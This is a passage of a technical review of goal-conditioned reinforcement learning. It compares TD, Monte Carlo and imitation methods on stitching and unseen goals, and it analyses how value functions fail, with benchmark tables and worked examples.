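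*Q-WSL* (Lei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method from the same group, combines the two kinds of learning. Its policy maximises a Q-value learned by TD and also imitates relabelled actions, with extra weight on the better ones. Its average success rate on four tasks with a Fetch arm and one with a robot hand was 81.2%, compared with 75.7% for DDPG with hindsight relabelling and 61.5% for the weighted imitation alone. On the hand task, though, DDPG did slightly better (64.8% against 59.8%). The test goals came from each task's usual range and were not chosen to require stitching, so the improvement may not be due to stitching.

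TD learning doesn't guarantee stitching either when a neural network replaces the table. In the box-moving experiments of Bortkiewicz and colleagues, agents trained on moves between adjacent quarters of a board were tested on diagonal moves. With one box, DQN was almost perfect, while two Monte Carlo methods did far worse in the test than in training. With four boxes, DQN's success fell to 0%. If an agent moves one box to the diagonal quarter before the others get there, it creates an arrangement that never occurred in training. Training had covered both halves of the diagonal move but not these states in between, so nothing ensured that the agent could reach even nearby goals from them.

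When Bortkiewicz and colleagues designed the task so that every arrangement in the test was familiar, contrastive learning, one of the Monte Carlo methods, also did well. It could move four boxes after training that required moving only three. In a similar test with three boxes, a quasimetric network did worse than a plain distance and learned more slowly. The researchers suspect this is because every move on the board can be undone in the same number of steps, so a network built for asymmetric distances adds complexity without benefit. The advantage that Myers and colleagues found for quasimetric networks doesn't extend to every environment.

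### Very deep networks

Bortkiewicz and colleagues found that larger critics stitched better. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested much deeper networks with contrastive learning. Networks for such tasks usually have 2 to 5 layers, but theirs had up to 64 in most experiments and up to 1,024 in a few. Residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, made the deep networks easier to train. Performance improved by a factor of 2 to 50, often in sudden jumps as layers were added. With 4 layers, a simulated humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked there. In a U-shaped maze, a humanoid controlled by a 256-layer network learned to vault over the wall.

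To test generalisation to longer distances directly, researchers trained an ant in a U-shaped maze on starts and goals no more than 3 units apart, then tested it on unseen pairs with goals up to 6 units away on the other side of the wall. With 4 layers, the ant reached only the easiest goal, 4 units away. With 16 layers it had moderate success, and with 64 it sometimes reached the most distant goal. The paper describes this as partial stitching.

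Plots of the critics suggest a reason. In another version of the maze, where the ant has to start by moving away from its goal, the 4-layer critic gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between, while the 64-layer critic's high values followed the corridor. Kang and colleagues had reduced the same kind of leakage by changing how the network combines the state and the goal, so depth may be another way to reduce it.

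Deeper networks also explore better, which changes the data they learn from. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by training a deep and a shallow network on the same data, which a third network had collected. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the third network was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. Depth therefore helps a network learn from good data but can't make up for missing data, and some of the improvement in the stitching test may have come from better exploration.

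The benefit of depth also depends on the training method. SAC and TD3, two TD methods, gained nothing from having more than 4 layers and sometimes got worse. Even contrastive learning gained little from depth when trained on OGBench's fixed recordings. Adding layers alone is therefore unlikely to fix a critic like DDPG's.

### When distant training goals do harm

Hindsight relabelling makes it easy to train on distant goals if nearby ones aren't enough, but Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) found in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* that this can make the policy worse at what it already does well.

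The effect is hard to detect in an ordinary test because distant goals are also harder to reach. Zhou and colleagues therefore used an oracle planner, a program that knows the best route, to give the policies a series of subgoals during each test, each a fixed number of steps ahead. All the policies faced the same tasks with equally close subgoals, and differed only in how distant their training goals were. The tasks were moving two, three or four cubes with a robot arm and operating a scene with drawers and locks.

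Imitation policies became much worse at reaching nearby subgoals as their training goals became more distant. Policies trained by reinforcement learning suffered less, and how much less depended on the objective and the type of policy. Policies could still perform well when some training goals were distant but most were close. Replacing some of the goals with unrelated states from the dataset harmed every method.

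The paper explains these results by how much a goal reveals about the action. The measure is the conditional mutual information I(A;G|S), the average reduction in uncertainty about the action A from learning the goal G when the state S is already known. One of the paper's examples is a robot that has to put three cubes in place, which it can do in six different orders. If the recordings use all six equally often, the goal reveals this much about which cube the robot picked up first:

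| Goal taken from the recording after | Cubes that could have been first | Information about the first choice |
|---|---|---|
| One cube is in place | 1 | 1.58 bits |
| Two cubes are in place | 2 | 0.58 bits |
| All three are in place | 3 | 0 bits |

Any first choice is consistent with the final arrangement, so a policy that imitates these recordings loses nothing by ignoring that goal. Zhou and colleagues prove that the information a future state gives about the first action never increases with distance, if the recorded behaviour and the world depend only on the present state. This is because an action can affect a distant state only through the states in between. The information falls whenever routes that began with different actions merge, including when an agent makes a mistake and later corrects it.

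Reinforcement learning has a second source of information about the goal, because Q-values depend on it. The paper compares the policy that training aims for with one that ignores the goal, and proves that

E[ (difference between the two policies)² ] ≤ E[Δ²] / (8α²) + I(A;G|S)

The difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities the two policies assign to the same set of actions. Δ is the highest Q-value among the available actions minus the lowest, and a smaller α makes the policy favour high Q-values more strongly. The information is measured in natural-log units. Imitation has only the second term, but the first term also shrinks with distance. If the best action leaves the agent d steps from the goal and the worst leaves it d + 2 steps away, their values differ by γ^d − γ^(d+2). With γ = 0.99, this is 0.018 when d is 10 but only 0.00013 when d is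 500.

This explains why a policy might ignore distant goals, but not why it would get worse at nearby ones, which are still informative. A lookup table would store the two cases separately, so the harm must come from the network they share. Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly a small change in the goal or the state affected the policy's action. As the training goals became more distant, the goal's share of this sensitivity fell for goals at every distance, including nearby ones. They acknowledge that the sensitivity is not an estimate of the mutual information, but we would expect this pattern if the network had learned to ignore its goal in general.

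The finding is consistent with the theorem of Myers and colleagues, which requires a policy that solves nearby goals everywhere. Training on distant goals can prevent a policy from meeting that requirement. But the oracle supplied the subgoals, so the experiment doesn't show that a policy trained on nearby goals could reach a distant one without them.

It also suggests that a critic and a policy may need different training goals. In the example with A, B and C, TD learning can stitch recordings together only because it replays one with a goal from another. Zhou and colleagues found that training a policy on unrelated goals like these harms it.

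### Learning distant goals from a short-range teacher

One way to avoid the damage is to train a teacher policy on nearby subgoals only, then use it to train a student for distant goals. An existing method, SAW, gives the student the final goal and trains it to copy the teacher's action for a waypoint on the same trajectory, which in effect turns planning invariance into a training loss. The loss gives more weight to waypoints that bring the agent closer to the goal, according to a learned value function.

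Zhou and colleagues added a second term, which they call Sobolev bootstrapping. It penalises the difference between the student's and the teacher's slopes with respect to the state:

‖ ∂π_student(s,g)/∂s − ∂π_teacher(s,w)/∂s ‖²

The student must now choose similar actions and also respond similarly to small changes in the state. This is the idea behind slope matching for critics, applied to a policy. Across 16 OGBench environments, it raised the average success rate from 56% to 64%. The rate rose in 13 of them, stayed the same in one, and fell by one or two percentage points in two point mazes. Some of the results, averaged over eight seeds, were:

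| Task | SAW | SAW with slope matching |
|---|---|---|
| One cube | 72% | 86% |
| Two cubes | 40% | 57% |
| Three cubes | 4% | 30% |
| Four cubes | 0% | 3% |
| Scene | 63% | 74% |
| 4×4 puzzle | 26% | 41% |
| Ant, giant maze | 73% | 87% |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 35% | 39% |

SAW already copies the teacher's actions, so the improvement comes from adding the slopes. Merely penalising large slopes raised success with three cubes from 4% to at most 5%. The student also became more sensitive to its goal, although the new term covers only the slope with respect to the state. The largest gain, from 18% to 74% success, came when the robot had to move just one of three cubes and ignore the others, which suggests that the original policy had been reacting to the wrong cubes.

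In the mazes, part of the gain came from the teacher's smaller network. When Zhou and colleagues gave the teacher the same architecture as the student, success in the giant ant maze fell from 87% to 80%, and the humanoid's advantage in its giant maze disappeared. The improvement on the cube tasks remained.

Slope matching was less reliable with RIS, a similar method that generates its own waypoints. It raised RIS's success rate from 21% to 47% in the large humanoid maze but lowered it from 81% to 59% on the one-cube task. With slope matching, SAW also took about 1.6 times as long to train on the four-cube task and almost 4 times as long in the giant humanoid maze. Using a short-range teacher isn't always best. On the 3×3 puzzle, SAW with slope matching succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 95% for GCIQL, a goal-conditioned version of IQL with no teacher.

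## Does supervised learning ever generalise better than value learning?

When an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings, supervised policy learning, or imitation, can reach unseen goals more often than value learning. But the best imitation methods use a learned value function to decide which actions to copy, and without one, imitation usually does worse than a good value-based method. The main evidence comes from *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which trained both kinds of method on the same recordings and tested them in regions the recordings left out. Imitation is different from the supervised Q-fitting that Bechtle and colleagues criticised.

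### Training on half a circle

In the simpler of two experiments, a point moves on a plane by up to 1 unit in each direction per step. The right action is always the goal minus the current position, g − s, clipped to that limit, so an agent that learned this rule could reach any goal. The training goals lay mainly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10, and the test goals covered full circles of radius 10 and 20. An agent that had mastered only the training goals would score about 50% on the small circle and 0% on the large one.

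Yang and colleagues compared these methods:

- Plain imitation copies the recorded action for the recorded goal.
- Relabelled imitation also treats states reached later on the trajectory as goals.
- Weighted imitation relabels too, but gives more weight to actions that a learned value function rates highly.
- DDPG with relabelling represents ordinary value learning.
- CQL (conservative Q-learning) adds a penalty to DDPG that lowers the Q-values of actions missing from the recordings. Researchers call this pessimism.

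The table gives average success rates over five seeds, with the small circle first and the large circle second:

| Method | 10 clean recordings | 10 noisy recordings | 50 noisy recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 67% / 45% | 29% / 6% | 57% / 10% |
| Relabelled imitation | 72% / 3% | 66% / 12% | 98% / 33% |
| Weighted imitation | 82% / 40% | 94% / 53% | 96% / 81% |
| DDPG | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 60% / 16% |
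| CQL | 39% / 1% | 52% / 16% | 84% / 75% |

Plain imitation generalised to new goals only when the recordings were clean, because it copies bad actions along with good ones. Relabelling helped on the small circle but sometimes hurt on the large one. Relabelled goals never lie beyond the end of the recording, so the policy may have had less training on distant goals.

DDPG failed on its training goals too, so its zeros don't show how well it generalises to new ones. Its critic overestimated the value of some actions that weren't in the recordings, and the agent couldn't try those actions to correct the estimates. CQL avoids this mistake, but with clean recordings its trajectories stayed in the upper half of the plane.

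Yang and colleagues conclude that pessimism holds back generalisation, but their own tuning results suggest that the amount matters. With 50 noisy recordings, changing the strength of CQL's penalty gave these results (a strength of 0 is DDPG):

| Penalty strength | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small circle | 60% | 77% | 95% | 84% | 76% | 57% |
| Large circle | 16% | 46% | 66% | 75% | 52% | 21% |

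A moderate penalty greatly improved success on unseen goals, but a strong one cancelled most of the benefit. With only 10 clean recordings, CQL did not exceed 9% on the large circle at any penalty strength. Pessimism was therefore most harmful when the recordings covered little of the plane.

### The robot benchmark

The larger experiment used a simulated robot arm and a robot hand. For most of its nine groups of tasks, Yang and colleagues kept only recordings from one region, such as those in which a box started and stayed on the right side of a table. They tested each agent on 9 familiar tasks and 17 new ones. Four of the new tasks changed only the starting position and kept the goals in the familiar region, so the benchmark also measures some generalisation to new starting positions.

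Their own method, GOAT, refines weighted imitation. The table shows average success rates over five seeds, and the last column divides the rate on new tasks by the rate on familiar ones:

| Method | Type | Familiar | New | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAT, cautious values | Weighted imitation | 91.2% | 70.9% | 78% |
| GOAT | Weighted imitation | 90.3% | 67.9% | 75% |
| WGCSL | Weighted imitation | 88.1% | 62.1% | 70% |
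| IQL | Weighted imitation | 89.3% | 60.0% | 67% |
| GoFAR | Weighted imitation, no relabelling | 83.3% | 40.5% | 49% |
| CQL | Pessimistic value learning | 68.7% | 46.5% | 68% |
| MSG | Pessimistic value learning | 68.5% | 43.1% | 63% |
| DDPG | Value learning | 44.6% | 23.7% | 53% |
| GCSL | Relabelled imitation | 62.3% | 28.8% | 46% |
| Plain imitation | Imitation | 59.5% | 21.7% | 36% |

Weighted imitation ranked highest, but plain and relabelled imitation did much worse than CQL on the new tasks. When moved to new tasks, CQL also kept about as large a share of its success as WGCSL and IQL did. Its lower score there therefore seems to reflect weaker learning overall more than a particular weakness on new goals. It almost completely failed to slide a puck to a new place and to control the hand, where its scores on familiar tasks were already low.

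Results on individual tasks are more mixed. When the arm had to pick up a box and place it on the unfamiliar side of the table, CQL's success rate fell only from 92% to between 82% and 84%. When the arm had to lift the box higher than in any recording, CQL's success rate fell from 100% to 45%, while GOAT's fell from 100% to 72%.

MSG, which trains five Q-networks and lowers its value estimates where they disagree, is a cleaner test of pessimism. Increasing the reduction from 5 to 7 times the disagreement raised success on familiar tasks from 68.5% to 69.9% but lowered it on new tasks from 43.1% to 39.4%. Researchers who test only on familiar tasks can therefore miss excessive pessimism.

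GOAT's lead over WGCSL is less certain than its lead over plain imitation. Yang and colleagues chose GOAT's uncertainty setting, and a second setting for the cautious version, separately for each group of tasks. They found that the best uncertainty setting varied by task and said the method needed a more stable way to estimate uncertainty.

### Imitation guided by a value function

GOAT trains its policy to reproduce recorded actions, each with a weight of

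w = u(s,g) · exp( 2A(s,a,g) ) · ε

The advantage A measures how much better an action is than what the policy would normally do:

A(s,a,g) = r + γV(s′,g) − V(s,g)

An action with an advantage of 0.5 gets an exponential weight of 2.72, and one with −0.5 gets 0.37, so the policy learns about seven times as much from the better action. The factor ε is 1 for actions whose advantage is above a threshold and 0.05 for the rest. In most tasks, the threshold rises during training until only the top fifth of actions keep their full weight. The factor u gives more weight to combinations of state and goal for which the estimates of five value networks differ more.

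All three factors depend on Q-functions that GOAT trains by TD learning, so GOAT is a hybrid of imitation and value learning. Adding its components one at a time shows how much the value function contributes. Some of the figures below combine the paper's ablation with its main results:

| Component added | Success on new tasks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 21.7% | |
| Relabelled goals | 28.8% | 7.1 |
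| Advantage weights | 53.1% | 24.3 |
| Less weight for poor actions | 62.1% | 9.0 |
| Average of five value networks | 63.4% | 1.3 |
| Uncertainty weights | 67.9% | 4.5 |
| Cautious value estimates | 70.9% | 3.0 |

About 42 of the 49 points gained came from components that use the value function. The last of these components is a mild form of pessimism, which trains the Q-functions with a loss that penalises overestimates more than underestimates, by a factor of nine in some tasks. The best method on unseen goals therefore estimated action values conservatively, even though it deliberately trained on unfamiliar goals.

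The kind of value function also mattered. When Yang and colleagues replaced GOAT's Q-functions with functions of the state and goal alone, success fell from 90.3% to 87.8% on familiar tasks and from 67.9% to 51.4% on new ones. The policy learned by imitation in both cases, so a good part of its generalisation must have come from the values. Only the hand did about equally well with either kind.

Imitation can also use failures without TD learning. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) points out that relabelling turns every failed attempt into a success at something else, which discards the fact that the attempt missed its original goal. An agent that gathers its own data may then keep reinforcing bad habits, and weighting the relabelled examples doesn't restore the lost information.

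Zhang and colleagues' method, GCSL-NF, trains a function of the state, action and goal to predict success. The target is 1 for a relabelled goal. For the original goal, it is a learned measure of how close the attempt came, based on which states tend to occur near each other in time. With discrete actions, the agent takes the one with the highest predicted success. Zhang and colleagues call this supervised learning, but the function is used like a Q-function and learns from final outcomes, much like Monte Carlo regression. They report that the method matched or beat leading methods based on self-imitation and hindsight relabelling.

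### What the generalisation bound explains

Yang and colleagues support GOAT's design with a bound on how much return a policy loses on new tasks compared with an expert:

loss in return ≤ 2R/(1 − γ)² · [ imitation loss + expert gap + distribution shift + √( (log 2|Π| + log 1/δ) / 2m ) ]

R is the highest possible reward per step, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and m is the number of training examples. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. It assumes that the expert's choice of action for a given state and goal is the same in training and testing.

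The imitation loss measures how far the learned policy is from the one it is copying. Ordinary training on the weighted examples reduces it.

The expert gap arises because the learner has no true expert to copy. Instead, it copies the recorded behaviour, with better actions weighted more heavily. Advantage weights and the threshold bring this behaviour closer to the expert's. The threshold also helps when the recordings contain several good ways to reach a goal, since a policy that averages them may follow none of them. But a higher threshold leaves less data to learn from.

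The distribution shift is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that training and testing give to the same set of starts and goals. Yang and colleagues prove that if the test distribution is unknown, spreading the training examples evenly minimises the worst-case shift. Suppose there are ten goals and a test can give each a probability of at most 0.5. With even training, the worst test uses just two goals, for a shift of 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6. If five of the goals each have only 2% of the training data, a test on two of those gives a shift of 2 × (1 − 0.04) = 1.92. GOAT's uncertainty weights approximate even coverage, because value networks' estimates tend to differ most where data are scarce.

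Quadrupling the number of examples halves the last term. Relabelling creates more examples, but copies of the same trajectory are not independent, so the benefit is smaller than the formula implies.

The bound is too loose to explain the benchmark results. With the paper's γ of 0.98 and a maximum reward of 1, the factor in front of the brackets is 5,000, but no policy can lose more than 50, the highest possible return. When the test goals lie entirely outside the training region, the distribution shift is 2 and the bound is at least 10,000. Reweighting can't help there because those goals have no examples to weight. Success in such regions must depend on how the networks extrapolate, which the bound leaves out. The bound is more useful for identifying what a designer can improve.

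### TD or Monte Carlo targets?

If the value function matters this much, the choice of training target does too. TD learning and Monte Carlo regression estimate the same quantity when both evaluate the policy that generated the data, whereas Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, analyse the case in which the value is the probability that the robot will succeed. The Monte Carlo target is the final outcome, 0 or 1, and the TD target is the success probability at the next step. They prove that, if the next step's probability is correct, the two targets have the same average but the TD target varies less.

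Suppose a state is equally likely to lead to a good state, where the robot succeeds 90% of the time, or a bad one, where it succeeds 10% of the time. The correct value is 0.5. The Monte Carlo target is 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.25, while the ideal TD target is 0.1 or 0.9, with a variance of 0.16.

In practice, TD learning has to estimate the next value. If the network wrongly values the good state at 0.7, the TD targets average 0.4, and more visits to the first state won't remove this bias. After n attempts, the typical error is √(0.25/n) for Monte Carlo and √(0.01 + 0.09/n) for TD. TD is therefore more accurate with fewer than 16 attempts, and Monte Carlo is more accurate beyond that. TD is usually better when data are scarce, unless its estimates of later states are badly wrong.

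Wu and colleagues also compared the two targets on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They trained a vision-language model to predict success from recent camera images, using 1,600 recorded attempts with about as many successes as failures. The results, averaged over four groups of tasks, were:

| Measure | TD | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions rise during an expert demonstration (1 is best) | 0.84 | 0.37 |
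| Predictions fall when the demonstration runs backwards (1 is best) | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Successes rank above failures (1 is best) | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Squared error at the end of an attempt (0 is best) | 0.06 | 0.04 |

TD's large lead is on the two measures of steady progress, which don't measure accuracy. If a robot nearly always succeeds from some state onwards, the correct prediction stays close to 1 rather than rising steadily. The squared error does measure accuracy, but only at the end of an attempt, when both methods learn from the same outcome. The comparison therefore shows that TD gave a more informative signal of progress, but not that its intermediate probabilities were more accurate. It also doesn't test generalisation to unseen goals, because the training attempts covered every task in the benchmark.

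Hu and Xu argue for Monte Carlo targets in VPFlow (October 2026). Relabelled goals have exact returns, so training doesn't need a slowly updated copy of the network to supply targets. VPFlow uses these returns to train a value function together with a model that predicts the effects of actions. It then searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a high predicted value. Its average success rate on 17 OGBench datasets was 63.2%, compared with 32.9% for the best non-hierarchical baseline. On 13 datasets with camera images, the rates were 37.6% and 27.5%.

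Most of that lead came from the search. Without it, VPFlow's success rate over all 30 datasets was 28.0%, while the best baseline's works out at about 26%. Hu and Xu's main ablation compares predicting values with predicting future states, but both versions use Monte Carlo targets, so it can't show whether TD targets would have done worse. The results show that Monte Carlo values can be good enough to plan with, which is demanding because a search tends to exploit their errors.

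These targets are also biased, because VPFlow trains its values only on goals that come later on the same trajectory. Suppose an agent reaches a certain goal in five steps on one attempt in ten and never reaches it on the others. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the true value is 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.059, but training only on the successful attempts gives 0.59. The training contains no signal that a goal is hard to reach, so the network may overestimate the value of unfamiliar goals.

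### Longer tasks and further practice

The ranking changes on longer tasks. Yang and colleagues' robot recordings lasted only 50 steps, whereas OGBench includes large mazes and tasks with several stages. The baseline results that Hu and Xu report for OGBench (without camera images) include relabelled imitation, GCIQL, which uses TD learning, and contrastive learning, a Monte Carlo method:

| Environment | Relabelled imitation | GCIQL | Contrastive |
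|---|---|---|---|
| Point mazes | 16.0% | 27.8% | 29.8% |
| Ant mazes | 19.8% | 35.0% | 61.8% |
| Cubes | 2.0% | 27.8% | 8.2% |
| Scene | 5.0% | 51.0% | 19.0% |
| Puzzles | 0.5% | 36.8% | 2.0% |

Relabelled imitation came last everywhere on OGBench. The Monte Carlo method did best in the ant mazes and the TD method did best at manipulation, although the two methods also differ in their losses and networks. OGBench mostly tests new pairings of familiar places, so these results are more about long tasks and stitching than about goals in a new region.

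Task length may also explain why two studies disagree about distant training goals. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, giving less weight to distant relabelled goals lowered WGCSL's success on new tasks from 62.1% to 59.5%. Zhou and colleagues found that distant training goals made imitation worse, but they used tasks with several stages, where the final goal may be little help in choosing the next action. In a 50-step task, even the farthest goal usually shows which way to move.

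The ranking also depends on whether the agent can keep practising. Yang and colleagues collected their robot recordings from agents that had learned the tasks by practice, using DDPG with hindsight relabelling. DDPG did badly in the benchmark because it had to learn from those recordings without any practice. In another experiment, they trained agents on one side of the table and then let them practise over the whole of it. DDPG was more efficient than the supervised methods at this stage, and it learned fastest when it started from GOAT's policy and value functions. Starting from relabelled imitation was about as slow as starting from random networks, probably because that method doesn't train a value function that DDPG could start from.

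## How do value functions fail on new goals?

An agent that misses its goal may have stalled halfway, circled beside the goal, run into a dead end or walked competently to the wrong place. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another. Researchers have mostly studied each cause separately, using goals from the training range or new pairings of familiar places. Their experiments are therefore better evidence of how values go wrong than of how often they go wrong in a region without training goals.

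### False peaks

An agent that always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest value reaches its goal only if some neighbour is worth more than where it stands. The true values guarantee this wherever the goal is reachable. With a reward only at the goal, a state is worth γ times the average value of the states that the best action leads to, so at least one of those states must be worth more. Learned values carry no such guarantee. Suppose that a network gets one value wrong on the line of five positions, with the goal at 5:

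| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Learned value | 0.656 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

If the agent can stand still, it will stay at 2, because the neighbouring positions have values of only 0.656 and 0.81. From 3 it will step left and get stuck at 2. Because of one wrong value, the agent cannot reach the goal from three of the four starting positions.

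Bagatella and Martius (2023), in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, define such a false peak as a state with a higher value than every other state within one step, but a lower value than some state further away. Its depth is the largest number of steps within which no state has a higher value. The false peak at position 2 has a depth of 2, because the goal is three steps away and position 4 is worth less than 0.95.

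Bagatella and Martius found false peaks in values learned from curious exploration, in which an agent seeks out situations where the predictions of its learned dynamics models differ. The agents explored four simulated environments: a maze, a kitchen with a robot arm, a pushing task, and a room with buttons to press in order. Each dataset had 200,000 steps, or about two hours of robot time. The researchers then trained goal-conditioned values on these datasets, without further practice, and compared two ways of using the values over nine seeds.

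One was an ordinary actor network, and the other was a planner, which uses a learned model of the dynamics to search for the sequence of H actions that ends in the most valuable state. It takes the first action, then searches again. An actor trained on the critic's gradient pursues the same objective as a planner with H = 1, so any false peak can trap it. On the line, a planner with H = 2 also stays at position 2, but one with H = 3 finds the goal. Bagatella and Martius prove that planning can't leave a false peak if H is no greater than the peak's depth, and that it always finds a higher value if H exceeds the depth of every false peak. Their proof assumes an exact model, a perfect search and a world where the agent can stay put.

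The planner usually did better than the actor. Its advantage was largest in the pushing task, where the actors failed regardless of which algorithm trained them. Algorithms with corrections for learning from recorded data were not consistently better than plain TD3, perhaps because curiosity-driven exploration had covered the environments fairly evenly.

Bagatella and Martius tested the link between false peaks and failure more directly by training 30 value functions per environment and looking for peaks too deep for a 15-step planner to escape. Attempts that avoided such peaks generally succeeded more often, although the link was weaker in the pushing task, which needs only short plans. They detected the peaks by sampling states, so the counts are noisy.

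Planning did not solve the maze or the button task, where errors extended beyond the planner's horizon. The remedy was to rebuild long-range values from short-range ones, which tend to be more accurate. The method samples states from the recordings, links them in a graph, and labels each link with the learned value of getting from one state to the other. It removes as many of the lowest-value links as it can without disconnecting the agent from the goal, and multiplies the values along a route. Suppose a goal is 20 steps away and the network gives it a value of 0.3 instead of the correct 0.12. If the route has four 5-step links, each with an accurate value of 0.59, multiplying them gives 0.59⁴, which is the correct 0.12.

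The graph raised success considerably in both long tasks, and combining it with planning worked well in all four environments. But pruning removes only links that look long. If the network gives a high value to a place just across a wall, that false shortcut remains after pruning. The method also needs more computation at every step, and a planner can exploit errors in its model of the dynamics. The method leaves the value function unchanged, so the false peaks are still there for any actor trained on it.

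### Goals the policy never enters

Some policies fail on the last step. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained small value networks on an 8-by-8 grid with a reward only at the goal. Training drew goals from every cell, so no test goal was new. Even so, agents trained by TD learning reached the goal from only 44% of starts on average, with a range of 26% to 67% across 20 seeds.

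Dash measured each goal's local support, the share of its neighbouring cells from which the policy steps into the goal. A goal in the open has four neighbours, so if the policy enters it from three of them, its local support is 0.75. This measures the policy's behaviour, not the amount of training data near the goal. If local support is zero, the agent can't reach the goal from any other cell, because the last step must come from a neighbour.

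A simple rule flags a goal as failing if its support is 0.5 or less. Dash counted a goal as failing if the agent reached it from fewer than a quarter of the starts. The F1 score below combines the share of flagged goals that really failed with the share of failing goals that the rule flagged, and 1 is perfect. The failure rates and the last column are calculated from Dash's figures:

| Setting | Goals that failed | F1 of the rule | F1 of flagging every goal |
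|---|---|---|---|
| TD, 8×8 | 52% | 0.925 | 0.68 |
| TD, more goals at the edge | 49% | 0.881 | 0.66 |
| TD, 8×8 with walls | 53% | 0.897 | 0.70 |
| Monte Carlo, 8×8 | 74% | 0.891 | 0.85 |
| TD, 12×12 | 78% | 0.921 | 0.88 |

The rule worked in every setting, but its high scores for Monte Carlo training and the larger grid are less impressive because most goals failed there anyway. A ranking test avoids this problem by comparing one failing and one non-failing goal for the same agent. The failing goal had the lower support 91% to 97% of the time on average, counting ties as half. The rule needs a trained policy, so it can't predict failure before training, but it takes at most four checks per goal instead of a trial from every cell.

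High support doesn't guarantee success, because the agent may never get near the goal. To find out where it goes instead, Dash drew an arrow from each cell to the next cell the policy would choose. Every path of arrows must end at the goal, at a cell where the agent gets stuck, or in a loop. Across 7,760 combinations of agent and goal, paths from at least half the grid led to a single wrong end point in 54% of cases, where success averaged 7%. In another 24.5%, the paths split among several end points, and success averaged 24%. Paths from at least three-quarters of the grid led to the goal in only 17% of cases.

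Those figures include the failures that local support already detects. The graphs add more information about goals away from the edge that had full support but that the agent still reached from fewer than 75% of starts. The larger grid had 119 such cases. In 68% of them the paths split among several end points, and in only 3% did a single wrong end point dominate. The graphs show where the agent ends up, but not why the network learned those values.

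These failures may come from missing training data at the goal itself rather than around it. Episodes end at the goal and never start there, so the network never receives a target for the value of the goal cell. The policy enters the goal only if this untrained value is higher than the values of the alternatives. Counting the reward for entering the goal when comparing moves might prevent many of these failures, but Dash did not test this. Dash instead raised the share of training goals at the edge of the grid from 44% to 70%. Average success rose only from 44% to 46%, and success still varied widely between seeds.

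### Values that are too high

When TD learning pairs a state with a goal from another recording, there may be no chain of recorded steps from the state to that goal. *Conservative Offline Goal-Conditioned Implicit V-Learning* (Ke, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls such pairs unconnected and shows how their values can mislead the agent elsewhere.

Suppose that each step gives a reward of −1, with no discounting, and that the goal has value 0. One recording goes from s1 to s2 and then to the goal, so s2 is worth −1 and s1 should be worth −2. A second recording goes from s1 to s3 and stops. No recorded step leaves s3, so TD learning has no target for its value, which stays at its initial setting, say 0. Going from s1 to s3 then appears to be worth −1 + 0 = −1, better than the −2 of the real route, so the agent learns to take the dead end. If the second recording ran for ten steps before stopping,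 its route would appear to be worth −10, and the agent would prefer it to any real route of more than ten steps.

A neural network's value for s3 would change from its initial value, but it would depend on how the network generalises rather than on evidence about s3. The leakage through walls that Kang and colleagues described is a different error, because it can occur even between places that the recordings connect.

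Ke and colleagues first tested the effect by varying how often the goal came from the same recording as the state. In a large point maze where the recordings already connected the test starts and goals, GCIVL did best when every goal came from the same recording as the state. In a version that required stitching recordings together, it failed whatever the mix of goals. Leaving out goals from other recordings therefore avoids the harm but also gives up stitching.

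Their method, CGCIVL (one of the methods compared with LAVL on OGBench), adds a penalty that lowers the values of randomly paired states and goals. By itself, the penalty would also lower the values of goals that are reachable by joining recordings. A quasimetric network limits this effect. In the example, s1 is 1 step from s2, and s2 is 1 step from the goal, so the triangle inequality keeps the value of s1 from falling below −2. No such bound applies to s3, so the penalty can keep lowering its value. CGCIVL uses two networks because a strict quasimetric can hinder TD learning. An unrestricted network learns by TD, and a quasimetric network is trained to match it while also applying the penalty. The unrestricted network is then trained towards the quasimetric network's values on random pairs.

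Average success rates over eight seeds included:

| Task | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | HIQL | CGCIVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, large maze, stitching | 12% | 31% | 84% | 13% | 98% |
| Point, giant maze, stitching | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| Ant, giant maze, stitching | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 36% |
| Humanoid, giant maze, stitching | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 34% |
| 3×3 puzzle | 6% | 95% | 1% | 12% | 13% |

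QRL reached 84% and 50% in the point mazes, which suggests that the quasimetric accounts for much of the improvement there. Removing the quasimetric from CGCIVL hurt performance badly, especially in stitching tasks, but so did removing the penalty. Too strong a penalty also hurt performance, and Ke and colleagues had to find the right strength by trial and error. The puzzle result shows that CGCIVL can't replace GCIQL on every task.

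Another approach is to change which goals the agent trains on. Yang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, train a classifier to estimate whether a goal is reachable, then sample the likelier goals more often. The classifier learns from later states in the same recording, which are labelled reachable, and from random goals, which are left unlabelled because some of them are reachable too. The method improved performance on six manipulation tasks, with the largest gain, nearly 50%, on turning a block in a robot hand. However, the classifier's only input is the learned Q-value, so it may classify an unreachable goal with an inflated Q-value as reachable and keep it in training.

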